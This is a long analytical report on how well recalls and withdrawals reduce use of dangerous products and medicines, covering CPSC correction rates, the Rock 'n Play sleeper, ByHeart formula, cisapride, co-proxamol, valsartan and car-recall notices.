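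The 65 percent includes unsold stock held by manufacturers, distributors and shops. Suppose companies corrected 90 percent of the stock they held and 6 percent of the products consumers had. An overall rate of 65 percent would then require about 70 percent of all the recalled units to have been in company hands:

0.70 × 90 + 0.30 × 6 ≈ 65

The 90 percent is an assumption, although manufacturers achieved about that rate in 2016. The calculation shows that a recall's overall rate can be high mainly because the company caught the defect before selling most of the stock. Only the consumer-level rates matter for the danger in people's homes.

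| Recalls in the CPSC analysis | Share of products with consumers that companies corrected |
|---|---|
| All products | about 6% |
| Announced by press release | 6% |
| Direct notice to all or nearly all buyers | about 50% |
| Price under $20 | 4% |
| Price $1,000 to $4,999 | 15% |
| Price $10,000 or more | about 32% |
| Personal care products | about 30% |

People are more likely to respond to a recall when the product is expensive. The 15 percent figure for products costing $1,000 to $4,999 is an exception caused by a single recall, which covered about 1.6 million products and had a low correction rate. Without that recall, the figure would be about 33 percent. The CPSC evidently pooled the products from all recalls in a group, so a few very large recalls can largely determine the group's figure.

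Kids In Danger, a child safety group founded by the parents of a boy who died in a recalled portable cot, reports a higher rate for children's products. For *Recall Reality* (2024), the group requested the monthly reports on 96 recalls from 2022. Only 34 sets of reports covered at least nine months and contained no obvious errors. In these recalls, companies corrected an average of 22 percent of the products that consumers had.

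The missing reports probably make that average look better than it is. In 23 cases, the records were redacted under a law that gives companies a say over what the CPSC releases about them. These recalls were on average 4.7 times as large as the ones with usable reports, and had more reported incidents. One covered 2.2 million baby rockers, while the usable reports included a recall of just 84 toys.

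Kids In Danger also seems to have averaged the rates of individual recalls, which gives small recalls as much weight as large ones. If one recall corrects 5 percent of a million products and another corrects 50 percent of 10,000, the rates average 27.5 percent, but the two recalls together correct only 5.4 percent of the products. The 22 percent figure is therefore not evidence that recalls have improved since the CPSC's analysis, or that parents respond better than other owners.

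### How much difference does direct notice make?

CPSC staff regard direct notice as the most effective way to get products back, and cite the gap between 6 and 50 percent. Direct notice probably does help, but by less than that gap suggests. The CPSC lets a company issue a more limited "recall alert" instead of the usual press release only if the company can contact all or nearly all buyers. Such companies tend to sell different products from other companies, so some of the gap is probably due to the products.

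At the 2017 meeting, consultant Walt Sanders described a recall of $8,000 bicycle frames that could crack. The manufacturer had a list of all 425 buyers, so it contacted them directly and repaired the frames, and the CPSC agreed not to issue a press release. These owners would probably have responded well to any announcement they saw, because the frames were expensive and a crack could cause a crash.

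The 30 percent rate for personal care products has a similar explanation. The category includes two recalls, each of about 200,000 emergency transmitters, which people use to call for help. Cave said the response was very high because the companies had the owners' contact details and the devices might not work in an emergency.

A fairer test would compare recalls of the same kind of product with more and less direct notice. Child car seats come close. Since 1993, US manufacturers have had to supply a postage-paid registration card with each seat. CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012) cites a government evaluation in which registration rose from 3 percent to an average of 27 percent in 1996 to 2000. The repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8 to 21.5 percent. If registration caused the whole increase, there was about one extra repair for every three extra registrations:

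(21.5 − 13.8) / (27 − 3) ≈ 0.32

That is a large effect, though smaller than the 44-point gap in the CPSC's analysis. It is also uncertain, because other things may have changed after 1993 and parents who return a card may be unusually careful. Still, direct notice appears to have worked better for car seats than RetractoBot's emails did for retracted papers, probably in part because a car-seat manufacturer writes to the people who have the seats, whereas RetractoBot could not write to authors who had not yet cited a paper.

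Public notice also reaches some owners. The same CPSC report covered 32 recalls of cots and pushchairs from 2010 and 2011, involving more than 13 million products. The companies tried to contact about 467,000 customers directly but received about 1.2 million inquiries. Fifteen companies that reported no direct notice received more than 450,000 of those inquiries. Some people may have inquired twice, but many must have heard about the recalls through the news, the internet or friends.

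Companies often don't know who their customers are, which is the main obstacle to notifying them directly. One furniture manufacturer told the CPSC that about 9 percent of buyers returned its warranty card. Shops may have more customer details from online orders and loyalty schemes, but someone has to search those records and contact the customers.

### Products that owners throw away

GAO objected to the CPSC's reliance on the correction rate because the rate also leaves out products that people throw away in response to a recall, such as a toy from a fast-food meal. In these cases the recall has worked, but the company has no correction to report.

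Chuck Samuels, a lawyer at the 2017 meeting, argued that the CPSC should measure recalls against the number of products still in use. CPSC staff had tried this in their study of cots and pushchairs. They assumed that a family uses a cot for two years and a pushchair for three, and allowed for second-hand use. They estimated that only 6.3 million of the 13 million products were still in use when the recalls began. This adjustment raised the average correction rate from 15 to 20 percent. Product age explains some of the low response, but most of the products thought to be in use were not corrected. The study could not count owners who heard of the recall and threw the product away.

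The correction rate can also overstate how many products were fixed. When the remedy is a repair kit, the company knows how many people requested one but not how many installed it. Some repairs also fail. In 2022, the company behind Black+Decker garment steamers recalled about half a million of them because they could spray hot water, and offered a free replacement part. By April 2024, it had received 317 more complaints. Murray reports that 94 of these involved steamers that either had the repair or came with the supposedly safer design. The company then recalled 1.6 million steamers and offered refunds.

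Another problem, raised by Nancy Cowles of Kids In Danger, was that the CPSC's analysis covered only closed cases, and a recall with a poor response is likely to stay open longer. Cave replied that such cases would close eventually, but accepted that those still open might be the ones with problems.

A representative of the retailer Target said her company judged recalls by counting the injuries that followed. Cowles pointed out that a child can die in a recalled product five or ten years later, and the CPSC found that injury reports didn't necessarily show whether an injury was related to the recalled hazard. According to GAO, the CPSC said in 2023 that it would also track visits to each company's recall page, divided by the number of products recalled. This measures awareness of the recall rather than whether people still use the product, and someone who visits the page and then throws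 the product away still won't be counted in the correction rate.

Companies could count more of these disposals if they accepted proof of them. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) found that some already did, refunding $200 or more to owners who sent a few details and a photo showing they had made the product unusable. Others would refund $2 or $3 only if the customer sent the product back or took it to a shop. Owners have little reason to do that for $2, so they probably throw the product away or keep using it.

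### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

The Rock 'n Play was an infant sleeper that held the baby at an angle. Fisher-Price sold it from 2009 to 2019 for $40 to $149. On April 5, 2019, the company and the CPSC warned parents about it after 10 infants had died, but did not recall it. Three days later, *Consumer Reports* linked it to 32 deaths. On April 12, Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million sleepers.

CPSC's *Fisher-Price Recalls Rock ‘n Play Sleepers Due to Reports of Deaths* (2019) told owners to stop using the sleeper at once and contact the company for "a refund or voucher". Only people who had owned the sleeper for six months or less could get the refund, according to Kids In Danger's *KID's Statement on the Fisher-Price Rock ‘n Play Sleeper Recall* (2019). Everyone else could get a voucher, whose value depended on the sleeper's age. Kids In Danger predicted that this offer would discourage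 people from taking part in the recall.

A CPSC commissioner later listed further obstacles in CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock ‘n Play as Tragedies Mount* (2023). A full refund required a receipt, and the vouchers were for other Fisher-Price products. The company warned that its remedy would take three to four months, by which time many infants would have outgrown such products. The commissioner threw away his own Rock 'n Play rather than accept a voucher, so it presumably counts as uncorrected.

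By March 2022, the company had accounted for only 9.5 percent of the sleepers, according to figures from its parent company, Mattel, in KSAT's *Companies not doing enough to warn parents of infant inclined sleep products* (2023). KSAT concluded that more than 4 million could still be in use. The number in use must have been far lower, since many of the sleepers were years old and families had surely thrown out a large share. But some owners do keep them, such as a mother who commented under the Kids In Danger statement that she had saved hers for five years for her next child.

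Some carers hadn't heard of the recall despite heavy press coverage. *Some Day Cares Still Use Recalled Fisher Price Rock ’N Play Sleepers* (Grassullo, 2019) reports that *Consumer Reports* found one in ten day-care centres had used a Rock 'n Play or similar sleeper months after the recalls, and that many of these centres were unaware of the danger. Another mother wrote to Kids In Danger that the shop where she bought her sleeper had not contacted her, although it could have found her in its customer records.

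Fisher-Price and the CPSC reannounced the recall on January 9, 2023. By then, people had reported about 70 more deaths, bringing the total to about 100, according to CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023). At least eight of the infants died after the 2019 recall. The notice does not give dates for all the other deaths, but most of the 70 probably occurred before that recall and were reported later. Fisher-Price said it could not confirm the circumstances of some deaths, or that the product was a Rock 'n Play.

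If about 92 infants died in the nine and a half years before the recall and eight in the following three years and nine months, deaths fell from roughly ten a year to two. This is a much larger improvement than the 9.5 percent correction rate would suggest. But the drop doesn't show how many owners responded to the recall, because sales had stopped and most of the infants who used the sleepers in 2019 would soon have outgrown them. The count of later deaths may also be incomplete.

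The 2023 announcement again offered a refund or voucher. Repeating a notice can reach people who missed it, including second-hand owners, but it does little for those who knew about the recall and decided the offer wasn't worth the trouble. In *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric on the Reannouncement* (2023), the CPSC's chair reminded shops and online marketplaces that reselling recalled products is illegal, and reported four deaths after the recall of a similar sleeper made by Kids2.

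### Recalled formula still on the shelves

The 2025 recall of ByHeart infant formula shows that shops, too, can fail to stop selling a recalled product, even when the hazard is deadly. This should be the easy part of a recall, since shops have stock records and tills that can block a sale.

The FDA and other health agencies recommended that ByHeart issue a recall on November 7, after linking its formula to infant botulism, a form of poisoning that can paralyse a baby. ByHeart recalled two lots the next day and all its formula on November 11. Officials counted 28 confirmed and 20 probable cases, according to Insurance Journal's *CDC Declares ByHeart Infant Botulism Outbreak Over, Probe Continues* (2026). It was the world's first known botulism outbreak from infant formula.

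In December, the FDA sent warning letters to Target, Walmart, Kroger and Albertsons for leaving recalled ByHeart formula on sale. Food Safety News' *FDA warns retailers who failed to pull recalled ByHeart formula* (2025) reports that inspectors had found it in Target stores in 20 states. Kroger stores in ten states had it on their shelves between November 12 and 19, according to the letter quoted in Marler's *Target, Walmart, Kroger and Albertson*. Brown's *FDA* (2025) reports that some shops still had it on November 26, fifteen days after the full recall.

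Most shops seem to have removed the recalled formula. The FDA and its partners made more than 4,000 store checks and found recalled formula at over 175 locations, according to *FDA Warns Walmart, Target, Kroger and Albertsons* on the news aggregator Particle.news. If each check was at a different store, about 4 percent of the stores still had it. But a recall of contaminated formula needs to do better, because parents may reasonably assume that formula on a shelf is safe.

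Blocking the product at the till did not always work. One Target store sold a can on November 16 despite an electronic block, and stores in Arkansas promoted single-serve packs with a $2 sale sign, according to Particle.news' *FDA Warns Walmart, Target, Kroger, Albertsons Over Recalled ByHeart Formula*. The FDA called Target on November 19 and sent seven follow-up emails by December 8. In a letter quoted by Claims Journal's *Target, Walmart Get FDA Warning for Selling Recalled Baby Formula* (2025), the agency said the company had still not shown that it had fixed the problem. Target's head office obviously knew about the recall by then, but it had failed to get every store to act on it.

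### What EU law has required since December 2024

The EU has made several of these practices compulsory. Its General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 13, 2024, requires companies to notify all affected consumers they can identify, directly and without undue delay, using any contact details they already hold. Companies that run loyalty schemes or register products must let customers give contact details for safety messages alone. This may reassure people who avoid registration because they expect advertising, a worry the CPSC report describes. When a company cannot reach everyone directly, it must publicise the recall as widely as possible through other channels.

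The regulation also requires a written recall notice to carry the headline "Product safety recall", show and describe the product, explain the hazard and tell people to stop using the product immediately. The notice must not play down the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or by saying that nobody has reported an accident. American agencies routinely call recalls voluntary. The word accurately describes the legal procedure, but an owner could easily take it to mean that the danger is slight or that responding is optional.

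Companies must normally let consumers choose between at least two of three remedies: a repair, a replacement or a refund of at least the price they paid. They may offer just one if the others would be impossible or disproportionately expensive. The remedy must be free and timely, and consumers can claim a refund if the company doesn't complete a repair or replacement within a reasonable time. A voucher like the one most Rock 'n Play owners got would not be enough.

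The American data give these rules some support. The car-seat figures suggest that direct notice increases repairs, and Cave reported that owners responded better when a company offered several remedies. But companies that offered a choice may have differed from the others in other ways, as may those that knew their customers. The argument for controlling the wording depends more on how people perceive risk. CPSC staff noted in 2012 that owners may keep using a recalled product if they think the risk is small, so a notice that makes the danger sound minor could fail even if every owner reads it.

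## Do warnings, recalls and bans stop people from taking a dangerous medicine?

Warnings to doctors barely changed how they prescribed a dangerous heartburn drug, while ending the supply of a dangerous painkiller cut suicides involving it by about 60 percent. Medicines are in one way easier to withdraw than cots. Patients use them up and have to go back to a pharmacy for more, so a regulator can end most use without persuading each patient. But many patients need the treatment. After companies recalled a contaminated blood pressure drug in 2018, most older patients in Ontario had a replacement within a month, but about a tenth still had none on record after three months.

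### How a medicine recall works

The FDA sorts drug recalls into three classes by hazard. In a class I recall, the medicine has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm. In class II, the harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. Class III covers faults that are unlikely to hurt anyone, such as a minor labelling error. In 2022, 6 percent of US drug recalls were class I, 86 percent class II and 7 percent class III, according to Harvard Health's *Drug recalls are common*.

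The class also guides how far down the supply chain a recall goes. In FDA's *Understanding Drug Recalls with Dr. Ileana Elder*, the head of the agency's drug recall branch says that, as a rule of thumb, only class I recalls extend to patients, while class II recalls stop at pharmacies and class III recalls at wholesalers. If companies follow this rule, more than nine in ten recalls are not meant to reach patients.

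Elder argues that taking every recall to the patient, whatever the risk, "would be detrimental to public health" because patients would lose access to drugs that pose no significant danger to them. Someone who hears that their heart medicine has been recalled may stop taking it that day. FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry* warns that stopping can do more harm than continuing to take the recalled medicine.

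The policy depends on the company judging the hazard correctly at the start. In May 2024, Glenmark Pharmaceuticals recalled potassium chloride capsules that had failed a test of how they dissolve. The notice the California Board of Pharmacy (2024) circulated on May 31 covered only pharmacies. Four weeks later, a second notice from the board extended the recall to consumers and warned that the capsules could raise potassium levels enough to stop the heart.

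ProPublica reports that more than 50 million capsules were potentially deadly. Glenmark has passed on reports of eight deaths among people who took them, though nobody has established that the capsules caused the deaths. The People's Pharmacy reports that one lawsuit concerns a 91-year-old woman in Maine whose recall letter arrived three weeks after she died. Glenmark denies responsibility for her death.

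Few people in the supply chain have a duty to tell patients about a recall. The federal rule on recall notices, eCFR's *§ 7.49 Recall communications*, requires a company to notify its "direct accounts", the businesses it sells to. The company then checks whether its customers got the message and acted on it. Under a related rule, reproduced on FindLaw, it may contact all of them, a sample or none, depending on the recall. Pharmacists usually have no legal obligation to tell a patient about a recall, according to Pharmacy Times' *4 Steps Patients Should Take When Their Medicine Is Recalled*, although most pharmacies have recall procedures and some contact their customers.

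### How many patients hear of a recall?

There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of affected patients who learn that a company has recalled their medicine, but recent research explains why it is so hard to tell them.

*Automating Individualized Notification of Drug Recalls to Patients* (Gadgil, Pavlakos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the University of California, San Francisco, built with the FDA. Each night, the software checked for new patient-level recalls, compared them with the medicines in patients' records and messaged any patient with a match. It worked in tests on fictitious patients, but the team decided not to use it with real patients.

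A clinic's records show what the doctor prescribed, but a recall usually covers only particular lots from one manufacturer. If a company recalled some lots of one strength of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, the software would alert every patient prescribed that strength, whoever had made their tablets. Patients often couldn't check whether their own tablets were affected, because only four US states and Puerto Rico require pharmacies to print the lot number on the label. The team expected the false alarms to frighten patients and swamp the clinics with calls.

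The researchers also showed the message to nine real patients. All nine wanted to receive such alerts, but only two would have opened the link to the details without prompting. Nine people are too few to estimate what share of patients would open it, and all nine used the clinic's online portal, which more than half of its patients had never used.

Dutch pharmacists have more direct contact with patients during recalls. They exchanged recalled medicines about 855,000 times between 2017 and 2021, according to *Patient perspectives on drug recalls in the Netherlands* (Annema, Nahar-van Venrooij and colleagues, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many patients they missed. In two focus groups with 13 patients, some had received a letter, email or call from their pharmacy, while others had first heard through the media. The researchers recruited most participants through pharmacy records, which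 would tend to leave out people nobody had contacted.

Some participants had heard of a recall but didn't understand it. One man discovered during the discussion that no recall had affected him. Another participant was so worried about a small cancer risk that they stopped treatment and put up with the pain, without asking the doctor for a replacement.

### Warning doctors about cisapride

Cisapride went on sale in the United States in 1993 as a treatment for heartburn. It could cause life-threatening heart rhythm disturbances in some patients, especially those who had certain other illnesses or took certain other drugs, including the antibiotic erythromycin. In June 1998, the FDA said doctors should not give cisapride to these higher-risk patients. The agency added this to the boxed warning on the label, and the manufacturer wrote to health professionals.

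Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, compared the year before this warning with the year after. They used the records of two private health plans and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, to check whether each cisapride user took another drug or had an illness that made cisapride unsafe. Cisapride was contraindicated for 26, 30 and 60 percent of users at the three sites before the warning, and for 24, 28 and 58 percent afterwards. Doctors were hardly more careful with new patients than with existing ones.

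The study had no comparison group, but that matters less than usual because there was so little change to explain. A bigger weakness is that the researchers measured the share of cisapride users who took it against the advice. If a doctor responded to the warning by no longer prescribing cisapride to anyone, that share would stay the same. The number of users fell by about 10 percent, from 24,840 to 22,459. If the fall was equal at each site, the number of patients taking cisapride against the advice fell by 13 to 17 percent, and the warning may account for some of that. But most of the dangerous prescribing continued, and *Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action*, a summary from AHRQ, the government agency that helped fund the study, attributes a reduction of only two patients per 100 users to the FDA's action.

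One possible explanation is that doctors didn't know what else their patients were taking. Another study, described in Public Citizen's Worst Pills, Best Pills, suggests this is at most half the story. Its researchers looked at 131,485 cisapride prescriptions from the period after warnings began to appear on the label, and found 4,414 that overlapped with a contraindicated drug. In half of those cases, the same doctor had prescribed both. (The overall rate, 3.4 percent, is far below Smalley's figures partly because it counts prescriptions instead of patients and leaves out conflicting illnesses.)

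The manufacturer, Janssen, withdrew cisapride from the US market in 2000. It kept a limited-access programme for patients whom other drugs had not helped (Richter, *Cisapride*). Only certified physicians could enrol patients, according to the Cleveland Clinic. Doctors, who under the earlier warning could prescribe cisapride unless they noticed a reason not to, now had to show a reason for using it.

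The campaign group Public Citizen objected that the drug would stay on open sale for another four months while the company set up the programme. It pointed to the diabetes drug phenformin, which the government had taken off the market immediately in 1978. A similar programme for exceptional cases was in place within weeks.

Some patients probably switched from cisapride to another drug with serious risks. Metoclopramide, an older drug for similar complaints, can cause a movement disorder called tardive dyskinesia. Its use fell when cisapride arrived and returned to its earlier level after cisapride left the market, according to an expert witness's report posted by dangerousdrugs.us (2009). The site covers lawsuits over medicines, but the witness cited a study published in 2004. The report doesn't compare the harm from the two drugs, so it cannot show whether patients were better off.

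### Phasing out co-proxamol

Co-proxamol was a British prescription painkiller that combined paracetamol with an opioid, dextropropoxyphene. It was often fatal in overdose. Between 1997 and 1999, it was involved in 766 suicides in England and Wales, about a fifth of all suicides by drug poisoning. In January 2005, the UK's drug safety committee announced that co-proxamol would be withdrawn by the end of 2007. It told doctors not to start new patients on the drug and to move existing patients to other painkillers, which it named. Patients who found it difficult to switch could stay on co-proxamol until the withdrawal.

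Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2012), in *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales*, fitted a trend to prescriptions and deaths in the 28 quarters before the withdrawal announcement, projected it over the following 24 quarters, and compared the projection with what happened. This method accounts for the fall in co-proxamol deaths that was already under way before 2005. The suicide figures include deaths where the coroner left the intent open.

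| Average per quarter, 2005 to 2010 | Projected from the earlier trend | Estimated with the withdrawal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-proxamol prescriptions | 1,018,000 | 482,000 | −53% |
| Suicides involving co-proxamol | 34 | 13 | −61% |
| Prescriptions for six other painkillers | 9,436,000 | 10,889,000 | +15% |
| Suicides involving other painkillers | 38 | 42 | Not statistically significant |

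Over the six years, the fall amounts to about 500 fewer suicides involving co-proxamol:

21 × 24 ≈ 500

With accidental poisonings, the estimate is about 600 fewer deaths.

Prescriptions for the substitutes rose, as the committee intended, but deaths involving them did not clearly rise. The best estimate is that suicides involving other painkillers increased by four per quarter (95 percent confidence interval, 8 fewer to 16 more), while those involving co-proxamol fell by 21. The interval is wide enough that substitution could have cancelled a large part of the benefit. That is unlikely, because other painkillers were involved in an average of 185 suicides a year from 1998 to 2004 and 168 from 2005 to 2010.

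Hawton and colleagues could not test whether some people turned to means other than poisoning. Total suicides did not fall measurably, but this is weak evidence either way. There were more than 1,100 a quarter, so a reduction of 21 would be hard to detect, and a recession began in 2008.

Coroners recorded 250 suicides involving co-proxamol during the three-year phase-out, when doctors could still prescribe it, and 58 in the three years after that. A faster ban would presumably have prevented some of the 250, but it would have forced patients with chronic pain to change drugs at short notice.

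Ireland withdrew co-proxamol abruptly in January 2006. *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital* found that hospital visits for overdoses involving the drug were 84 percent lower over the next three years than in the three years before. The study contrasts this with Hawton's earlier finding that suicides involving the drug fell 62 percent during Britain's phase-out. But the Irish figure covers years when the drug was already off the market. In the first three years after Britain's phase-out ended, suicides involving co-proxamol averaged 19 a year, 92 percent fewer than the average of 228 a year in 1998 to 2004, though this simple comparison doesn't account for the earlier downward trend. Both countries ended up with very little harm from the drug, but Ireland got there sooner.

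A few people in Britain still died from co-proxamol after 2007. Hawton and colleagues suggest that some doctors kept prescribing the drug when it was no longer licensed, and that some of the people who died may have had old tablets at home or bought it online. By 2010, the number of co-proxamol suicides had fallen to eight.

### The sudden recall of valsartan

Valsartan treats high blood pressure and heart failure. In July 2018, manufacturers in several countries recalled generic versions after tests found the suspected carcinogen NDMA in them. The FDA treated the contamination as a class II hazard because any increase in cancer risk was small and depended on long exposure. Uncontrolled blood pressure can cause a stroke much sooner, so the agency advised patients to keep taking their tablets until they had an alternative.

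Cynthia Jackevicius and colleagues followed 55,461 people in Ontario, aged 65 or over, who had a supply of recalled valsartan on the day of the recall. Within a month, 73.8 percent had switched to another angiotensin receptor blocker, the class of drug valsartan belongs to, and 8.8 percent had switched to valsartan that had not been recalled, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Examines Effect of Valsartan Recall* (2019). After three months, 10.7 percent had not filled a prescription for an alternative.

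The recall may have made fewer than a tenth of these patients stop treatment. Some people give up blood pressure drugs in any three-month period, and the published figure has no comparison group to show how many. A few of the patients may have died or had tablets left over, and others may have moved to a type of drug that the researchers did not count as a replacement.

Emergency visits for high blood pressure rose from 0.11 to 0.17 percent of the patients in the month after the recall, as The Hospitalist's *ED visits for hypertension in month after the 2018 recall spiked 55%* (2019) reports. The 55 percent increase sounds alarming, but in this group it means about 33 extra visits:

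55,461 × (0.0017 − 0.0011) ≈ 33

According to Healio (2020), the researchers could not tell whether these people had uncontrolled blood pressure or had only gone to get a new prescription. Visits and hospital admissions for stroke did not jump after the recall, but they began to rise slightly faster.

The American study *A Retrospective Cohort Study of the 2018 Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Recalls* (Devine, Tadrous and colleagues, 2024) compared 76,934 valsartan users with similar patients on related drugs that had not been recalled. Over the next six months, valsartan users had a 22 percent higher rate of cardiac events, a category that included heart attacks, strokes and visits for high blood pressure. Their rate of hospital, emergency and urgent-care visits for any reason was only 2 percent higher. Some of the increase in cardiac events may again come from people seeking prescriptions,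 since blood pressure visits were counted. The researchers matched the two groups statistically, but valsartan users may still have had worse heart health already.

The largest study is more reassuring, though it has a limitation. *Adherence, Switches, and Drug Spending After Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Recalls and Shortages* (Kim, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) followed 13.8 million Americans who took valsartan or one of two related drugs that companies recalled later that year, and compared them with 23.4 million people on similar drugs that stayed on sale. Switching rose by 8.5 percentage points in the first three months, but the share of days for which patients had medicine hardly changed in the following 18 months.

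However, the researchers stopped following each patient on the last day covered by a prescription for any of these drugs, so anyone who quit for good after the recall dropped out of the calculation and could not lower the average. The study shows that patients who carried on had few gaps in treatment, but not how many stopped altogether.

The rise in switching was modest partly because just 23 percent of the patients took valsartan, the only one of the three drugs that companies recalled in those first three months. If valsartan users did all the extra switching, about 37 percent of them changed drugs. That is still well below Ontario's rate, probably because everyone in the Ontario study had a recalled product, while many American users had tablets from unaffected lots.

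*A collaborative study of the impact of N-nitrosamines presence and ARB recall* found that valsartan's share of its drug class in Germany fell from 35.9 to 17.8 percent and that switching increased about thirtyfold. Most patients moved to candesartan, a closely related drug. *Impact of angiotensin receptor blocker product recalls on antihypertensive prescribing in Germany* found no sign in national dispensing data that patients as a whole went without treatment, although a small group could have done so without being visible in the national totals.

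### Why some withdrawals worked better

The cisapride warning relied on individual doctors to remember the list of conflicts and check it against each patient's records. The valsartan recall and the co-proxamol ban worked mainly by cutting supply, so a doctor who missed the news would eventually hear from a pharmacist who could not fill the prescription.

But co-proxamol prescribing also fell sharply before the ban took effect. Suicides involving the drug dropped from 189 in 2004 to 52 in 2007. British doctors therefore responded to official advice much more strongly than American doctors had responded to the cisapride warning. The British advice was probably easier to follow. It applied to every patient, so doctors didn't have to work out who was at risk, and it named the alternatives. It also set a final date, after which patients whose doctors had done nothing would be left without a painkiller.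 These are only two cases, from different health systems, so it is impossible to say which of these features mattered most.

How patients fare after a withdrawal depends heavily on the substitutes. Pharmacies already stocked several near-equivalents to valsartan. The painkillers that replaced co-proxamol were less likely to kill in an overdose. Cisapride's users had fewer good options, and at least some went back to a drug with a serious hazard.

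Sometimes patients have no substitute for a recalled product. The Dutch focus groups included people whose adrenaline injectors, which stop severe allergic reactions, had been recalled. One participant remembered a shortage of injectors and argued that a slightly faulty one was better than none. Companies that recall such a product have to weigh the chance that it fails against the certainty that a patient without one has nothing to use. When a baby sleeper is recalled, by contrast, parents can use an ordinary cot instead.

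Abrupt withdrawals would do less harm if patients could get a replacement without seeing a doctor first. Jackevicius told The Hospitalist that regulators notify prescribers, who don't know which patients have the affected product, while pharmacies have the lot numbers and know their customers. She suggested letting pharmacists make straightforward exchanges. Dutch pharmacists can already replace a recalled medicine with the same product from another manufacturer, but they need a new prescription to change the drug or dose. Only about 95,000 of their 855,000 exchanges involved a different class of drug.

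### Banned in one country, on sale in another

A regulator can control a medicine's supply only within its own borders. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers 462 prescription medicines withdrawn over suspected side effects between 1953 and 2013, identified from regulators' databases, reference books and journals. Only 43 of them (9 percent) were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 (39 percent) were withdrawn in just one country.

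These figures don't directly show how often a banned drug stays on sale elsewhere. Some of the 179 medicines may never have been sold in a second country, or their makers may have stopped supplying other markets without a formal withdrawal. But the gap between countries can last years. Britain announced the withdrawal of co-proxamol in January 2005, but the European Medicines Agency did not recommend the same step until June 2009, and the FDA told American manufacturers to stop production in 2010. Cisapride remained available in some European countries after leaving the US market, according to *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect*.

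Regulators can disagree in good faith because the evidence is often weak. In 71 percent of the withdrawals, the best available evidence was case reports, in which doctors describe patients who fell ill after taking the drug. These reports can reveal a danger, but they seldom show how common it is or whether the drug's benefits outweigh it.

A lack of resources also limits and delays withdrawals. Onakpoya and colleagues found 309 products withdrawn in Europe and 63 in Africa, where the delay after the first report of harm was also usually longer. They cite a World Health Organization finding that 39 percent of African countries lack adequate capacity to regulate medicines. Some of the difference may be because fewer of the drugs were on sale in Africa, or because withdrawals there are harder to find in published records.

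The first country to act is often slow as well. The median delay between the first published report of a side effect and the first withdrawal anywhere was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, it was three years. Within that group, the delay did not consistently shorten over time, even though reports of harm were appearing sooner after launch.

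## Which withdrawal mechanisms reduce use, and why?

Withdrawals tend to work best when users have little to do. Some people drop out at each step between hearing of a hazard and giving up the product, so removing steps usually reduces use more than publicizing the hazard alone. Most of the evidence is descriptive, because companies and regulators rarely apply a stronger measure to some users and withhold it from others.

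### Reach, attention and action

Where stopping is voluntary, a simple model gives the share of users who stop:

share who stop = share reached × share of those who take in the message × share of those who act

Take a company that recalls a heater (the figures are invented). Its letters reach 60 percent of owners, half of those owners read and understand the letter, and 40 percent of those who understand it return the heater:

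0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.12

Only 12 percent of the heaters come back. If the company managed to trace every owner, the share would rise to 20 percent:

1.00 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20

Even if the recall notice reached every owner, 80 percent of the heaters would remain in use. The actual share would probably be higher, because the calculation assumes that owners who are hard to trace respond as readily as the others.

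The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees American car recalls, requires manufacturers to post a letter to each registered owner they can identify. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) concludes that recall notices often fail because owners don't receive, understand or trust them. One manufacturer found that about 45 percent of owners with unrepaired cars might not be getting its notices. In older recalls, up to 30 percent of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year, so the addresses on file go out of date.

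Much of the NHTSA report draws on the recall of Takata airbags, which could explode and throw metal fragments into the car. The recall's independent monitor interviewed owners who had received several notices but had not responded at first, and often they could not remember any of the notices. Many owners thought the airbag might only fail to inflate, or that a seatbelt would keep them safe. Some suspected a scam. In a 2018 survey by the monitor, 40 percent of owners named inconvenience as the main reason for not dealing with a recall.

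GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), based on published research and interviews, also lists convenience, perceived danger and awareness among the main influences on repairs. It adds the car's age and the availability of parts. Both fit the model, since owners of old cars are harder to trace, and owners who want the repair can't get it until the part arrives.

### What each mechanism asks of the user

The mechanisms below are ordered by how much they require of the user, from most to least. The evidence is too uneven to rank them reliably by effect.

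| Mechanism | What the user still has to do | Best evidence on whether it reduces use |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Come across it, recognise the product and act | A statistical estimate for one car campaign; otherwise descriptive |
| Direct notice | Read it and act | Randomised for papers, with no effect found; mostly descriptive for products |
| Warning at the moment of use | Heed it | Descriptive |
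| Attractive remedy | Accept the offer | Descriptive |
| Block on supply | Find a substitute or go without | Controlled, for medicines |
| Remote repair or disabling | Little or nothing | Descriptive |

Public notice can reach owners whom letters have missed. In 2016, NHTSA began buying online ads for a web page where people could check their cars for recalls. *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (Pagiavlas, Kalaignanam and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the campaign added an average of 20,712 repairs to each recall that didn't involve airbags, over its first four quarters. The effect was stronger for older cars and for recalls that the press had covered, but weaker when the repair took longer.

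That average probably comes mainly from a few very large recalls. More than a quarter of American car recalls cover fewer than 600 vehicles each, according to NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), so most of the gain must have come from larger ones. The campaign was also nationwide, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers predicted the number of repairs that would have happened without it.

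Direct notice seems to work better when owners trust the sender. Several state motor vehicle departments have sent letters under their own logo to owners of cars with Takata airbags. NHTSA reports that these letters achieve repair rates two to three times those of manufacturers' notices alone. In Virginia, emails to about 37,000 toll-road account holders led to repair rates eight to ten times those of other outreach.

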